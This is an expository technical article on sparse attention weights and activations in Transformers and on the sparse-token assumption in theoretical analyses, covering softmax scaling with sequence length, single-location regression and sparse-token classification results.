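# Sparse attention and activations in Transformers, and the sparse-token assumption in theory

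## Attention weights, activations and the sparse-token assumption

A Transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence, such as a passage of text, by repeatedly passing information between its positions. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, and most large language models now use it. Researchers use "sparsity" for two patterns in trained Transformers. When the network updates its representation of one word, it usually gives most of the attention weight to a handful of other words. For any one input, most units in its feed-forward layers are at or near zero. Mathematical theories of Transformers often assume that the task is sparse too, meaning that the correct answer depends on only one or a few words of the input, whose positions change from one input to the next. Researchers disagree about whether the sparsity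 inside networks is a good reason to assume sparsity in tasks.

### How a head computes its weights

A Transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a learned vector called an embedding. Vaswani and colleagues used a vocabulary of about 37,000 tokens for English and German and vectors of 512 numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each with an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which transforms each token's vector separately. Both parts add their result to the incoming vector, so a token's vector accumulates information from layer to layer.

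The attention part consists of several heads working in parallel, eight per layer in the original design. A head multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices and so obtains a query, a key and a value. Queries and keys determine how much weight each token gets; values are what the head then averages. For a sequence of $L$ tokens, the head scores token $j$ against query token $i$ and turns the scores into weights with the softmax function:

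$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{l=1}^{L} e^{s_{il}}}, \qquad o_i = \sum_{j=1}^{L} a_{ij} v_j.$$

Here $d_k$ is the dimension of the query and key vectors and $o_i$ is the head's output for token $i$. The weights $a_{ij}$ form the attention map, in which each row belongs to one query token and sums to 1. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ keeps the scores from growing with $d_k$. Softmax depends only on the gaps between scores in a row, so adding 10 to every score leaves the weights unchanged. Doubling every gap makes the row more concentrated.

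The exponential of a finite number is always positive, so softmax returns an exact zero only when a score is masked. A network that writes text from left to right must not use words it has yet to write, so Vaswani and colleagues set the scores of later tokens to minus infinity. Those tokens then get zero weight because of their position, regardless of their relevance.

Other functions can give exactly zero weight to tokens that merely score low. Martins and Astudillo defined sparsemax in *From Softmax to Sparsemax* (2016). It projects the scores onto the set of probability distributions, so the row still sums to 1 but low-scoring tokens can get zero weight. *Adaptively Sparse Transformers* (2019) uses a wider family called entmax, with a parameter $\alpha$ that gives ordinary softmax at $\alpha = 1$ and permits exact zeros at any higher value. Softpick, which *Underscoring the Problem* (2026)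 analyses, also drops the requirement that a row sum to 1. Standard Transformers use softmax, so a "sparse" attention map in one of them has mostly *near-zero* weights, and identifying it as sparse requires choosing a threshold for what counts as near zero.

### How far ahead a token must be

Suppose one token scores 5 points above all the others, and the others tie. Its weight is

$$a = \frac{e^{5}}{e^{5} + (L-1)}, \qquad e^5 \approx 148.$$

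Among 100 tokens that comes to $148/(148+99)$, or 0.60. Among 10,000 tokens it comes to about 0.015. The token's lead is the same as before, but it now has 9,900 more rivals, and their tiny weights add up. To hold a weight $a$ as the sequence grows, the token needs a lead of

$$g = \log\frac{a}{1-a} + \log(L-1),$$

with natural logarithms. For $a = 0.60$ and $L = 10{,}000$ this is about 9.6. So the lead must grow like the logarithm of the length, by about 4.6 points for every hundredfold increase.

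| Tokens in the row | Weight of a token with a lead of 5 | Lead needed for a weight of 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.60 | 5.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.13 | 7.3 |
| 10,000 | 0.015 | 9.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00015 | 14.2 |

Nakanishi (2025), in *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention*, plots this case, with one score at +3 and the rest at −2, and calls the decline "attention fading". A lead of 5 is realistic. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, ran a code file of about 4,000 tokens through two of Google's open language models and measured the spread between the highest and lowest score in each head. The average was 5.7 in Gemma 2B and 5.8 in Gemma 7B. No token can lead by more than the spread, so in a 4,000-token row with a spread of 5.7 the top token gets at most about 7% of the weight. Some heads have wider spreads, which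 allow the top token more weight. The widest were 14.8 and 32.7.

Veličković and colleagues also prove that, in general, every weight in a row shrinks in proportion to $1/L$ if the scores stay within fixed bounds, as they do in a trained Transformer with a finite vocabulary. They trained a small single-head network to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. The head concentrated its weight on the right item at those sizes, but the weights drifted toward uniform as they repeatedly doubled the number of items.

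Training can make the lead grow by enlarging the query and key matrices, which widens the gaps between scores. Alternatively, the designer can multiply every score by a factor that grows with length; in the example, a factor of 1.92 turns a lead of 5 into 9.6. Nakanishi proposes a multiplier proportional to $\log L$, and the Qwen language models use a logarithmic one beyond their training length. *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) proves that $\log L$ is the critical order in a stylised model where all tokens are equally similar to one another. Each token averages over all tokens when the multiplier is too small and attends only to itself when it is too large.

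The logarithm is exact when one score is highest and all the others are tied, but scores in real rows vary more. *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention* (Hayase and Karakida, 2026) shows that the right multiplier depends on how many other scores lie within each distance of the highest. When they are all lower by the same gap $\Delta$, the multiplier is $\log L / \Delta$, as in the example. Earlier analyses put it at $\sqrt{\log L}$ for scores drawn at random from a normal distribution. In Hayase and Karakida's tests of Qwen-7B-Chat on texts longer than its training length, the model's predictions were best with the logarithm raised to a power between 2 and 2.5.

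### Feed-forward layers and their activations

After attention, the feed-forward layer takes each token's vector $x$ by itself, expands it into a larger set of hidden units, and compresses it again. The original version is

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = \max(0,\, xW_1 + b_1)\,W_2 + b_2,$$

which goes from 512 numbers to 2,048 hidden units and back to 512. The function $\max(0, z)$ has the name ReLU, and the numbers it returns are the hidden activations. A unit with a negative input returns exactly zero and adds nothing to the result. With ReLU, then, anyone can measure activation sparsity by counting zeros.

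Most current models make this harder. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tested layers in which one set of units gates another, among them SwiGLU:

$$\mathrm{FFN}_{\mathrm{SwiGLU}}(x) = \big(\mathrm{Swish}(xW) \otimes xV\big)\,W_2, \qquad \mathrm{Swish}(z) = \frac{z}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $\otimes$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The hidden activations are the products inside the large brackets. Swish equals zero only at $z = 0$. For negative inputs it returns a small negative number, about −0.03 at $z = -5$ and −0.0005 at $z = -10$. Shazeer found that the gated layers predicted missing text better than ReLU at equal size, offered no explanation, and credited "divine benevolence". The PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen model families all took up SwiGLU, as *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) recounts.

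As a result, many activations in current models are near zero but, like softmax weights, none are exactly zero. Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025) point this out in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, and note that researchers must therefore measure sparsity by setting small activations to zero and testing how this affects the model. Unlike activations, attention weights must sum to 1, so removing some means either rescaling the rest or losing part of the average.

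Activation sparsity is also distinct from pruning, which permanently deletes connections. With activation sparsity, a unit that is inactive for one input may be essential for the next. In *Sparsity in Deep Learning*, a survey of several hundred papers, Hoefler, Alistarh and colleagues (2021) treat sparsity that changes from example to example separately from permanent removal.

### The sparse-token assumption

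Write the input as tokens $x_1, \dots, x_L$, collect them in $X$, and let $y$ be the correct output. The sparse-token assumption is that

$$y = g\big(x_j : j \in R(X)\big) + \text{noise}, \qquad R(X) \subset \{1,\dots,L\}, \qquad |R(X)| \ll L.$$

The set $R$ of relevant tokens varies from input to input, and the learner must work out which tokens are in it. If $R$ were the same for every input, a model could learn which positions to ignore. The formula describes the task and does not mention attention, so whether it holds does not depend on the model's architecture.

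*When Do Transformers Outperform Feedforward and Recurrent Networks?* (Mousavi-Hosseini, Sanford and colleagues, 2025) gives the cleanest general version of the assumption, in which the output at each position depends on $q$ of the $N$ tokens, with $q \ll N$, and the input itself lists the positions to look up. *Transformers Provably Learn Sparse Token Selection While Fully-Connected Nets Cannot* (2024) also uses a subset of $q$ tokens, drawn uniformly at random. *High-Dimensional Analysis of Single-Layer Attention for Sparse-Token Classification* (Barnfield, Cui and Lu, 2025) studies a two-class problem where examples in one class have a faint signal added to a few randomly placed tokens and examples in the other are pure noise. Its motivating example is a tomography scan in which a small lesion could appear anywhere. *Attention Layers Provably Solve Single-Location Regression* (Marion,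 Biau and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the answer depends on only one token.

The formula is a weak assumption unless one limits how $R$ may depend on $X$. Veličković and colleagues call a function "sharp" if a constant number of its inputs suffices to express its output. Their example is the maximum, which always equals one of the inputs, but finding that input requires comparing them all. Parity is a more extreme case. Suppose the output is 1 if a binary string has an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise. Any string that contains both digits contains a token equal to the answer, so copying the right token gives the correct output, but all of the difficulty lies in choosing that token. The theoretical papers rule such cases out. Marion and colleagues and Barnfield and colleagues mark each relevant token with a fixed direction in its embedding, and Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues supply the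 addresses. They therefore assume both that few tokens matter and that a simple test identifies them, and much of the assumption's strength comes from the second part.

### Three claims under one word

"Attention is sparse" can mean three things. The first is that most weights in the attention matrix are small. The second is that removing those weights, or the tokens they fall on, hardly changes the head's output or the model's accuracy. The third is that only a few tokens carry the relevant information, which is the sparse-token assumption.

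A sparse-looking attention map does not guarantee that the computation can be made sparse. In the earlier row of 10,000 tokens, the leading token has 148 times the weight of any other, so a plot of the row shows one bright dot on a dark strip. Yet the other tokens together hold 98.5% of the weight. Keeping only the leading token and rescaling its weight to 1 changes the output from roughly the average of all the values to the value of a single token. Yang and Li (2026) stress in *Beyond Sparse Weights* that whether this does harm depends on the values, because the parts left out may cancel one another. If all 10,000 values were identical, any one token given a weight of 1 would reproduce the output exactly, even if the original weights were perfectly flat.

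Sparse attention weights and sparse activations also don't determine how many tokens the answer depends on. Suppose every row of a network's attention maps puts practically all its weight on one token, which is one place back in layer 1, two places back in layer 2, four in layer 3, and so on, doubling with each layer. If each layer adds what it fetches to what the token already holds, then after ten layers the last token holds the sum of 1,024 tokens, though no attention map had more than one large weight per row. Conversely, if a film review repeats its verdict ten times, a model can stay accurate after losing most of the text, even though no particular few tokens were the relevant ones. A large weight may also fall on an attention sink, a token that collects weight but contributes little to the output.

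Marion and colleagues assume sparsity because language tasks often depend on a few tokens, and they read the success of sparse attention as evidence of this. A different view is that theory should derive concentrated attention from training. Barnfield and colleagues partly do so by proving that two gradient updates are enough to concentrate the attention map, though on data constructed to be sparse. Yang and Li distrust the inference from sparse attention to tasks that depend on few tokens. In their analysis, the fact that a row has few large weights doesn't determine how much of the total those weights hold, what the head would output without the rest, or what the task requires.

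## The case for assuming that one token matters

Marion and colleagues give the fullest defence of the sparse-token assumption. They argue that language tasks often depend on a few tokens, and cite seven works on sparse attention, including sparsemax and the adaptively sparse Transformer. They note that such models compete with full attention while attending to fewer tokens, though how much an architecture's success can reveal about a task is debatable. Marion and colleagues also give an example from language, and a model, simple enough for proofs, in which attention succeeds and linear methods fail.

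### A label that turns on one word

In the example, each text has two sentences and the task is to classify the sentiment of the second. One text ends "And, I'm feeling good", and changing "good" to "awful" flips the label from positive to negative. Another ends "Everyone I know goes well in the end", where the relevant word is "well". The relevant word comes last in one text and earlier in the other, so a model can't learn to rely on a fixed position.

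The flip proves that the label depends on that word when the rest of the sentence stays the same, but the label may depend on other words too. Putting "not" before "good" also flips the label, and then the label depends on both words.

Marion and colleagues follow the example with an experiment on BERT, a Transformer that Google had already trained to fill in missing words. BERT puts a classification token (CLS) at the start of every input. This token has no content of its own, so any information about the text in its vector must have come through attention. The test inputs are pairs of sentences built from templates. The first sentence calls a city nice, dirty or the like, and the second describes an animal with a colour and another sentiment adjective, in either order. The label depends only on the sentiment adjective in the second sentence, so the adjective about the city is a distraction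 and the position of the relevant word varies. Without retraining BERT, Marion and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, to the CLS vector at each of the 12 layers and averaged the accuracies.

| Sentences | Number | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Training set | 15,552 | 1.00 |
| Same patterns and adjectives, other words new | 4,608 | 0.95 |
| New sentiment adjectives | 3,072 | 0.64 |
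| New sentence pattern | 144 | 0.75 |
| New adjectives and new pattern | 96 | 0.69 |

Before the first layer, accuracy was at chance (0.50) because the CLS vector is then the same for every sentence. BERT therefore carries information about one word, wherever it appears in the sentence, into the CLS vector in a form that a linear classifier can read. The drop to 0.64 on new adjectives suggests that the classifier partly learned particular words. The experiment doesn't show how often real tasks have a single relevant token, since the labels depended on one adjective by design. It is more relevant to a second feature that Marion and colleagues want theory to include, the representation of meaningful properties as directions in a network's vectors.

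### Single-location regression

Their model task, single-location regression, combines both features. The input is a sequence of $L$ random vectors $X_1, \dots, X_L$ with $d$ entries each. A hidden position $J_0$, which varies from sequence to sequence, marks the relevant token. The label is

$$Y = X_{J_0}^\top v^* + \xi,$$

where $\xi$ is noise with mean zero and variance $\varepsilon^2$. Given the hidden position, the tokens are independent, with

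$$X_{J_0} \sim \mathcal{N}\!\left(\sqrt{\tfrac{d}{2}}\,k^*,\ \gamma^2 I_d\right), \qquad X_\ell \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I_d)\ \text{ for } \ell \neq J_0.$$

The vectors $k^*$ and $v^*$ are unknown orthogonal unit vectors, the same for all sequences. The direction $k^*$ marks the relevant token, because only that token has a nonzero mean. The direction $v^*$ determines what that token contributes to the label.

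Marion and colleagues illustrate the two directions with "How are you doing sweetheart? To say the least, devastated." The direction $v^*$ represents positive or negative feeling, and several words may align with it, presumably including "sweetheart". The direction $k^*$ represents "expresses feeling *and* comes after the question mark", so only "devastated" aligns with it. They assume that a token's embedding encodes which side of the question mark it is on, and acknowledge that positional encodings don't usually work this way. In a real network, a word's vector can hold that information only after an earlier layer has found the question mark. The assumption that one *vector* suffices is therefore easier to defend for the middle layers, where vectors already contain some context, than for the words themselves.

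With the factor $\sqrt{d/2}$, the relevant token has an expected squared length of $d/2 + \gamma^2 d$, compared with $d$ for an irrelevant token. These are equal at $\gamma^2 = 1/2$, so a method that looks for unusually long vectors can't pick out the relevant token, and the learner has to find the direction $k^*$.

Once the learner has $k^*$, finding the relevant token is easy. With $d = 400$, the size Marion and colleagues use in their main simulations, the relevant token's score along $k^*$ has mean 14.1 and standard deviation 0.7, while the other tokens' scores have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Even among thousands of irrelevant tokens, hardly any would score above 5. The model has no sequences in which the relevant token is hard to recognise once $k^*$ is known, so all the difficulty is in learning $k^*$ and $v^*$ from labels.

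### From argmax to an attention head

Marion and colleagues build their predictor in three steps. Someone who knew $k^*$ and $v^*$ would pick the token with the highest score and read off its label:

$$T(X) = X_{\hat{\jmath}}^\top v^*, \qquad \hat{\jmath} = \arg\max_{\ell}\ X_\ell^\top k^*.$$

A learner has to estimate the two directions by gradient descent, which needs a function that changes smoothly, and argmax jumps. The second step replaces it with softmax, using trainable vectors $k$ and $v$ of length 1 and a multiplier $\lambda$ on the scores:

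$$T^{\text{soft}}(X) = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \frac{e^{\lambda X_\ell^\top k}}{\sum_{m} e^{\lambda X_m^\top k}}\; X_\ell^\top v.$$

This is what one attention head computes for the CLS token. The CLS token's query is the same for every sequence, so its scores vary only with the keys. If the query and key matrices each have a single column and the output is a single number, the key matrix is $k$, the value matrix is $v$, and the dot product of the CLS token with the query matrix only rescales $\lambda$. Reading only the CLS row loses nothing in a one-layer network, but in a deeper network later layers also use the other rows.

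The third step makes the mathematics tractable. In softmax each weight depends on every token's score, so Marion and colleagues replace it with the error function, which acts on each score separately:

$$T_\lambda(X) = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \operatorname{erf}\!\big(\lambda X_\ell^\top k\big)\, X_\ell^\top v, \qquad \operatorname{erf}(z) = \frac{2}{\sqrt{\pi}}\int_0^z e^{-t^2}\,dt.$$

The error function is 0 at 0 and levels off at $-1$ and $1$, and its averages over normal variables have exact formulas. Unlike softmax weights, the weights it gives can be negative and need not sum to 1, so the theorems below are about a variant of attention. Dohmatob (2025) studies the same task with softmax in *Understanding Softmax Attention Layers* and calls the gap between attention and linear models "a striking functional separation".

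### What attention gains over a linear predictor

The measure of performance is the average squared error, or risk. No predictor can have a risk below $\varepsilon^2$, the variance of the noise. The null predictor, which always predicts zero, has a risk of $\varepsilon^2 + \gamma^2$.

A linear predictor attaches fixed coefficients to each position. If the hidden position is equally likely to be anywhere, the best such predictor has a risk of

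$$\varepsilon^2 + \gamma^2 - \frac{\gamma^4}{\gamma^2 + L - 1}.$$

With one token, the last two terms cancel and the prediction is as good as possible. With $\gamma^2 = 1/2$ and ten tokens, the best linear predictor removes about 5% of the null predictor's avoidable error. With 100 tokens it removes 0.5%, and as $L$ grows it does no better than the null predictor. Each position is relevant in only one of $L$ sequences and adds noise in the rest, so the best coefficients shrink toward zero. Sparse regression methods such as the lasso don't help, because they select one set of positions for all sequences. A linear predictor would do perfectly well if the relevant token were always in the same position.

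The attention-like predictor with $k = k^*$ and $v = v^*$ has a risk that approaches $\varepsilon^2$ when $L \ll 1/\lambda^2 \ll d$. The relevant token's score is about $\lambda\sqrt{d/2}$, large enough that the error function returns nearly 1 and the token passes through almost unchanged. The other $L-1$ scores are of order $\lambda$ and their contributions have random signs, so together they add an error of order $\lambda\sqrt{L}$. For $d = 10{,}000$, $L = 10$, no label noise and $\lambda = d^{-0.4} \approx 0.025$, the exact formula gives a risk of about 0.007, compared with 0.47 for the best linear predictor and 0.5 for the null predictor.

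The restriction on length comes from the error function. With 1,000 tokens and the same $\lambda$, the many small contributions raise the risk to about 0.8, worse than always predicting zero. A smaller $\lambda$ would lower the risk, but argmax with the true $k^*$ would easily pick the relevant token, which scores about 71, while the highest of the others scores about 3. Normalising the weights, as softmax does, lets a token with a much higher score reduce the weights of the others.

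These results assume that the predictor already has the right directions. To study how it could learn them, Marion and colleagues analyze projected gradient descent, which takes a gradient step and then rescales $k$ and $v$ to length 1. They apply it to the exact average risk, as if the learner had unlimited data. For a constant $\lambda$ and a small enough step, they prove that $(k, v)$ converges to $(k^*, v^*)$ or to $(-k^*, -v^*)$, which gives the same predictions. The proof covers almost every starting point in a set where $k$ is at right angles to $v^*$, $v$ to $k^*$, and $k$ to $v$. Choosing a point in this set requires knowing $k^*$ and $v^*$, but random vectors in high dimensions are nearly at right angles, so a random start is close to the set.

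For random starts, the evidence is numerical. With 400 dimensions and ten tokens, all 30 runs recovered both directions when $\lambda$ decreased during training, and $v$ settled much sooner than $k$. Keeping $\lambda$ constant was less reliable. At $\lambda = 0.9$, the runs found $v^*$ but matched $k^*$ only partially (about 0.3, where 1 is perfect), and the risk stayed high. At $\lambda = 0.1$, some runs found neither direction, yet their risk was low. This can happen when the two vectors swap roles, with $k$ pointing along $v^*$ and $v$ along $k^*$. The weight then encodes the feeling and the value encodes the relevance, and for a small $\lambda$ their product can still be close to $Y$. The model then predicts well, although the relevant token's weight averages zero.

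Marion and colleagues also trained a full Transformer layer, with queries, a feed-forward part and softmax, on the task. It solved the task, and its weights aligned with $k^*$ and $v^*$, so the simplified predictor fairly represents what a real layer learns here. An attention layer needs the same number of parameters for any input length, whereas the number needed by an ordinary feed-forward network over the whole sequence grows at least linearly with the length.

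### Why softmax in particular

Duranthon, Marion and colleagues (2025) return to softmax in *Statistical Advantage of Softmax Attention* and give the task a narrower motivation. Language models with softmax attention are better at retrieving a fact from a long text than models with alternatives that need less computation, and single-location regression is a mathematical version of retrieval. Retrieval by definition depends on one place in the input, so the assumption needs no support from attention maps.

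They make the length $L$ random, and the relevant token no longer stands out more as $d$ grows. A token's score, rescaled to have a standard deviation of 1, is $\chi_\ell = X_\ell^\top k^*/\sqrt{d}$, and the label it would give is $z_\ell = X_\ell^\top v^*/\sqrt{d}$. In the *spiked* variant, the relevant token's score averages $\sqrt{\nu}$, where the signal strength $\nu$ stays fixed, and every other token's score averages 0. In the *max-correlation* variant, all tokens come from the same distribution, and each is chosen as the relevant one with probability proportional to $e^{\nu\chi_\ell}$. As $\nu$ grows without limit, the relevant token becomes the one with the highest score.

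Even someone who knows $k^*$ and $v^*$ must now guess where the relevant token is. By Bayes' rule, the probabilities and the best prediction are

$$P(J_0 = \ell \mid X) = \frac{e^{c\chi_\ell}}{\sum_m e^{c\chi_m}}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X] = \sum_{\ell} P(J_0 = \ell \mid X)\, z_\ell,$$

with $c = \sqrt{\nu}$ in the spiked variant and $c = \nu$ in the other. The formula on the left is a softmax. An attention head with $k = c\,k^*$ and $v = v^*$ therefore computes the best possible prediction, and each of its weights is the probability that the token in question is the relevant one. The lowest achievable risk, called the Bayes risk, equals the average weight that falls on irrelevant tokens when the labels have no noise.

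This gives softmax a justification that doesn't depend on how trained networks behave. It also shows that the ideal attention map for a sparse task need not be sparse. In the spiked variant with 100 tokens and $\nu = 1$, exactly one token determines the label, but the ideal head gives that token less than 3% of the weight on average because it can't identify it. With $\nu = 25$, the task is equally sparse, but the relevant token is easier to recognise, so the ideal head gives it nearly all the weight.

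Duranthon and colleagues compare softmax with linear attention, where the weight is $1 + \chi_\ell$ after training has scaled the scores. Their formulas give the following risks when the labels have no noise and the null predictor's risk is 1.

| Setting | Linear attention | Softmax attention |
|---|---|---|
| Spiked, $\nu = 25$, 100 tokens | 0.79 | about 0.02 |
| Max-correlation, $\nu \to \infty$, 10 tokens | 0.66 | 0 |
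| Max-correlation, $\nu \to \infty$, 100 tokens | 0.93 | 0 |
| No signal, always 2 tokens | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| No signal, 1, 2 or 3 tokens equally often | 0.50 | 0.39 |

In the spiked variant, linear attention's risk falls in proportion to $1/\nu$ as the signal strengthens, while softmax's falls exponentially. In the max-correlation variant, linear attention approaches the null predictor as sequences get longer. The last two rows show the effect of normalisation alone. With no signal, the best policy is a plain average. Softmax gives each token weight $1/L$ at any length, but linear attention has to use the same weight for all lengths.

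Other functions perform somewhere in between. A version of the error function that acts on each score separately performs worse when sequence lengths vary. Softplus, which grows linearly for large scores, handles varying lengths when normalised like softmax, but it falls further behind softmax as sequences get longer because it grows too slowly for one token to outweigh many. Softmax's advantage therefore comes from both its exponential growth and its normalisation by a total shared across tokens.

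The match between softmax and Bayes' rule also depends on all sequences sharing a single direction $k^*$. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová, 2026) keeps one relevant token but lets the direction that marks it vary between sequences, using a mixture of several fixed directions. It shows that averaging the outputs of several ordinary softmax heads generally does not reach the Bayes risk. Each head's weights must sum to 1, so a head tuned to a direction absent from the current sequence still spreads its weight over noise. Normalising all the heads together lets such a head switch off, which closes the gap. The softmax used in real Transformers is therefore optimal for the simplest version of the task but can become suboptimal after a modest change, even when one token still determines the answer.

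Real training also has limited data. Duranthon and colleagues let the number of training sequences and the dimension grow in a fixed ratio, and calculate the test risk with the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that isn't fully rigorous. Simulations with three-token sequences matched the calculation closely, even though ordinary optimisation could have got stuck in a bad solution. Softmax no longer reached the lowest risk possible from the same data, but the gap closed as the data grew, and softmax still beat linear attention in every setting tested.

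### The limits of the model

Marion and colleagues concede that their task has a fixed sequence length, independent tokens and an output that depends on a single token. But they argue that richer models would come "at significant technical cost" and that theirs keeps the aspects of language tasks that interest them. In the slides for their conference talk, they call it a "(reasonable?) model".

The reply is fair as far as the mathematics goes. Duranthon and colleagues lifted the restriction to one length, and the main conclusion became sharper. Peng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Diagonalized Attention for Individualized Regression*, lift all three. They allow lengths to vary, tokens to depend on one another and several tokens to matter, with one head for each. A head in their model scores each token by comparing it with itself, and they prove that suitable weights exist that locate the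 relevant tokens with high probability. The proof requires a relevant token's expected score to lead every other token's by at least

$$\max\left\{4r,\ 2\log\frac{L_{\max}-1}{\delta}\right\},$$

where $r$ bounds the random fluctuation of the scores, $L_{\max}$ is the longest length and $\delta$ is the permitted error in the weights. With at most 100 tokens and $\delta = 0.01$, the second term is 18.4. Dependence between tokens does no harm as long as this lead exists, so independence was a convenience. The result doesn't cover whether training finds the weights.

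The concession about the single relevant token is harder to dismiss because it concerns what language is like. Peng and colleagues trained their method on 3,000 short comments about films, products, shops and restaurants, each labelled positive or negative, using token vectors from a pretrained language model. It classified the comments more accurately than standard attention and the other methods they compared, and its single-head version did better than its multi-head version. The tokens it chose most often in positive comments included "great", "good", "best" and "excellent". For short reviews, where a word or two often shows the reviewer's opinion, these results support Marion and colleagues' claim.

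In negative comments, however, it chose "not" most often, and "good" and "like" were also among the top ten tokens. Peng and colleagues explain that these come from phrases such as "not good". Neither word in such a phrase determines the label alone, unless the language model's vector for "good" already encodes the negation. In that case the classifier needs only one vector, but the label still depends on two words.

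## What sparse-token models prove about attention

In a phrase like "not good", more than one word matters, so a theory of language tasks needs models with several relevant tokens. Barnfield and colleagues study a model in which some inputs carry a faint signal in $R$ of their $L$ tokens, and ask how strong the signal must be for a classifier to detect it. Other theorists ask how much width, memory or training data a network needs for similar tasks. Most of the results are separations, meaning that attention solves the task with little of some resource while another architecture provably needs far more.

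### A faint signal in a few of many tokens

An input is positive with probability $\pi$ and negative otherwise. Its tokens are vectors of $d$ numbers,

$$X_\ell = \theta\, v_\ell\, \xi + Z_\ell, \qquad \ell = 1, \dots, L,$$

where $Z_\ell$ is standard normal noise and $\xi$ is an unknown direction of length 1, the same for all inputs. In a positive input, $v_\ell$ is 1 for the $R$ relevant tokens and 0 for the others. In a negative input it is always 0. The relevant positions vary between inputs, and no position is relevant much more often than the rest. Someone who knew $\xi$ could score each token by $X_\ell^\top \xi$. Relevant tokens would score $\theta$ on average and the others 0, all with a standard deviation of 1, so $\theta$ measures the signal in units of noise. In single-location regression the relevant token's score grows with $d$ until the token is unmistakable. Here it stays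 at $\theta$ however large $d$ is.

Barnfield and colleagues compare attention with two linear classifiers. The pooled classifier averages the tokens and applies a linear rule to the average. The flattened classifier joins the tokens into one vector of $Ld$ numbers and gives each number its own coefficient. The attention classifier uses the same softmax-weighted average as the head in single-location regression,

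$$f(X) = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} a_\ell X_\ell, \qquad \hat{y} = \operatorname{sign}\big(f(X)^\top w + b\big),$$

where the weights $a_\ell$ are the softmax of the scores $\beta X_\ell^\top q$. The vectors $q$ and $w$ and the number $b$ are trainable, and the multiplier $\beta$ is fixed. If $q = 0$, all the weights are equal and this is the pooled classifier.

Pooling dilutes the signal because averaging shrinks it faster than the noise. Only $R$ of the $L$ tokens carry the signal, so its size in the average is $\theta R/L$. The noise of the $L$ tokens partly cancels, which leaves a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{L}$. The signal-to-noise ratio is therefore $\theta R/\sqrt{L}$. If the classes are equally common, the best pooled classifier errs with probability $\Phi(-\theta R/2\sqrt{L})$, where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function. For a fixed $R$, $\theta$ must grow like $\sqrt{L}$ to keep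 this error constant. The flattened classifier can treat positions differently, but this doesn't help when every position is usually irrelevant. Barnfield and colleagues prove that this classifier needs a signal of the same order.

Attention can discard most of the noise. Suppose $q$ points along $\xi$ and $\beta$ is so large that the head puts all its weight on the highest-scoring token. In a negative input, the highest score is the largest of $L$ standard normal numbers, which is about $\sqrt{2\log L}$ for large $L$. In a positive input, a relevant token scores about $\theta$. Barnfield and colleagues prove that the best achievable error tends to zero if $\theta$ exceeds $\sqrt{2\log L}$ by a fixed proportion while $R$ stays fixed. Their abstract describes logarithmic growth, but the theorem requires growth only as the square root of the logarithm.

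The table gives the signal needed for 1% error when one token is relevant and the classes are equally common. The attention column is for a head that picks the highest-scoring token and compares its score with the best cut-off.

| Tokens | Signal needed, pooled classifier | Signal needed, attention |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 47 | 6.0 |
| 10,000 | 465 | 7.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 4,650 | 7.9 |

The value of $\sqrt{2 \log L}$ is only 3.0 for 100 tokens and 4.3 for 10,000. The table's figures are higher because the relevant token's score also varies, and keeping the error to 1% requires a margin for that variation.

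The advantage depends on softmax. Barnfield and colleagues replace it with a fixed function that acts on each score separately, rises from 0 to 1 and is positive at zero. The classifier then needs a signal of order $\sqrt{L}$ again, because small contributions from many irrelevant tokens add up, as they do with the error function in single-location regression.

### Learning where to look

These thresholds assume the best possible $q$, $w$ and $b$. To study training, Barnfield and colleagues keep $L$ fixed and let the number of examples grow in proportion to $d$. All parameters start at zero, so at the first gradient step the head averages the tokens. That step leaves $q$ at zero, because reweighting the tokens changes nothing while $w$ is zero, but it gives $w$ a component along $\xi$. In long sequences, $w$ is only weakly aligned with $\xi$ after this step. With one relevant token, $\theta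 = 5$, equally common classes and as many examples as dimensions, their formula gives a cosine between $w$ and $\xi$ of 0.24 for 100 tokens and 0.025 for 10,000.

The hint is enough for the second step to move $q$. As the number of examples per dimension grows, the absolute value of the cosine between $q$ and $\xi$ approaches 1, and the remaining gap shrinks in inverse proportion to that number. Barnfield and colleagues then freeze $q$ and train $w$ and $b$ fully on new examples. In a simulation with ten tokens, one of them relevant, and $\theta = 5$, the resulting classifier had a lower test error than both linear classifiers. Because $L$ is fixed, the theorem doesn't show that training reaches the $\sqrt{2\log L}$ threshold as sequences get longer.

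The cosine can also be negative, in which case the head gives relevant tokens less weight than the others. The sign depends on the loss, the class balance and the learning rates. With logistic loss and a minority of positive examples, a large enough learning rate for $b$ guarantees a positive cosine. If $q$ aligns poorly with $\xi$, attention can do worse than the linear classifiers even with unlimited data for $w$ and $b$.

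Barnfield and colleagues also calculate each model's capacity, the largest number of training examples per embedding dimension that it can typically classify without error. The formulas are a conjecture, because one step of the derivation is heuristic, but they agree well with simulations. With two tokens, one of them relevant, and a well-aligned $q$, attention had a higher capacity than the pooled classifier but a lower one than the flattened classifier. The flattened classifier's capacity is always $L$ times the pooled one's, since it has $L$ times as many coefficients. Even on pure noise with balanced labels, where there is nothing to learn, the formulas give 2 for the pooled classifier and $2L$ for the flattened one. Capacity is therefore mainly useful for comparing attention with pooling, since both classify vectors of $d$ numbers.

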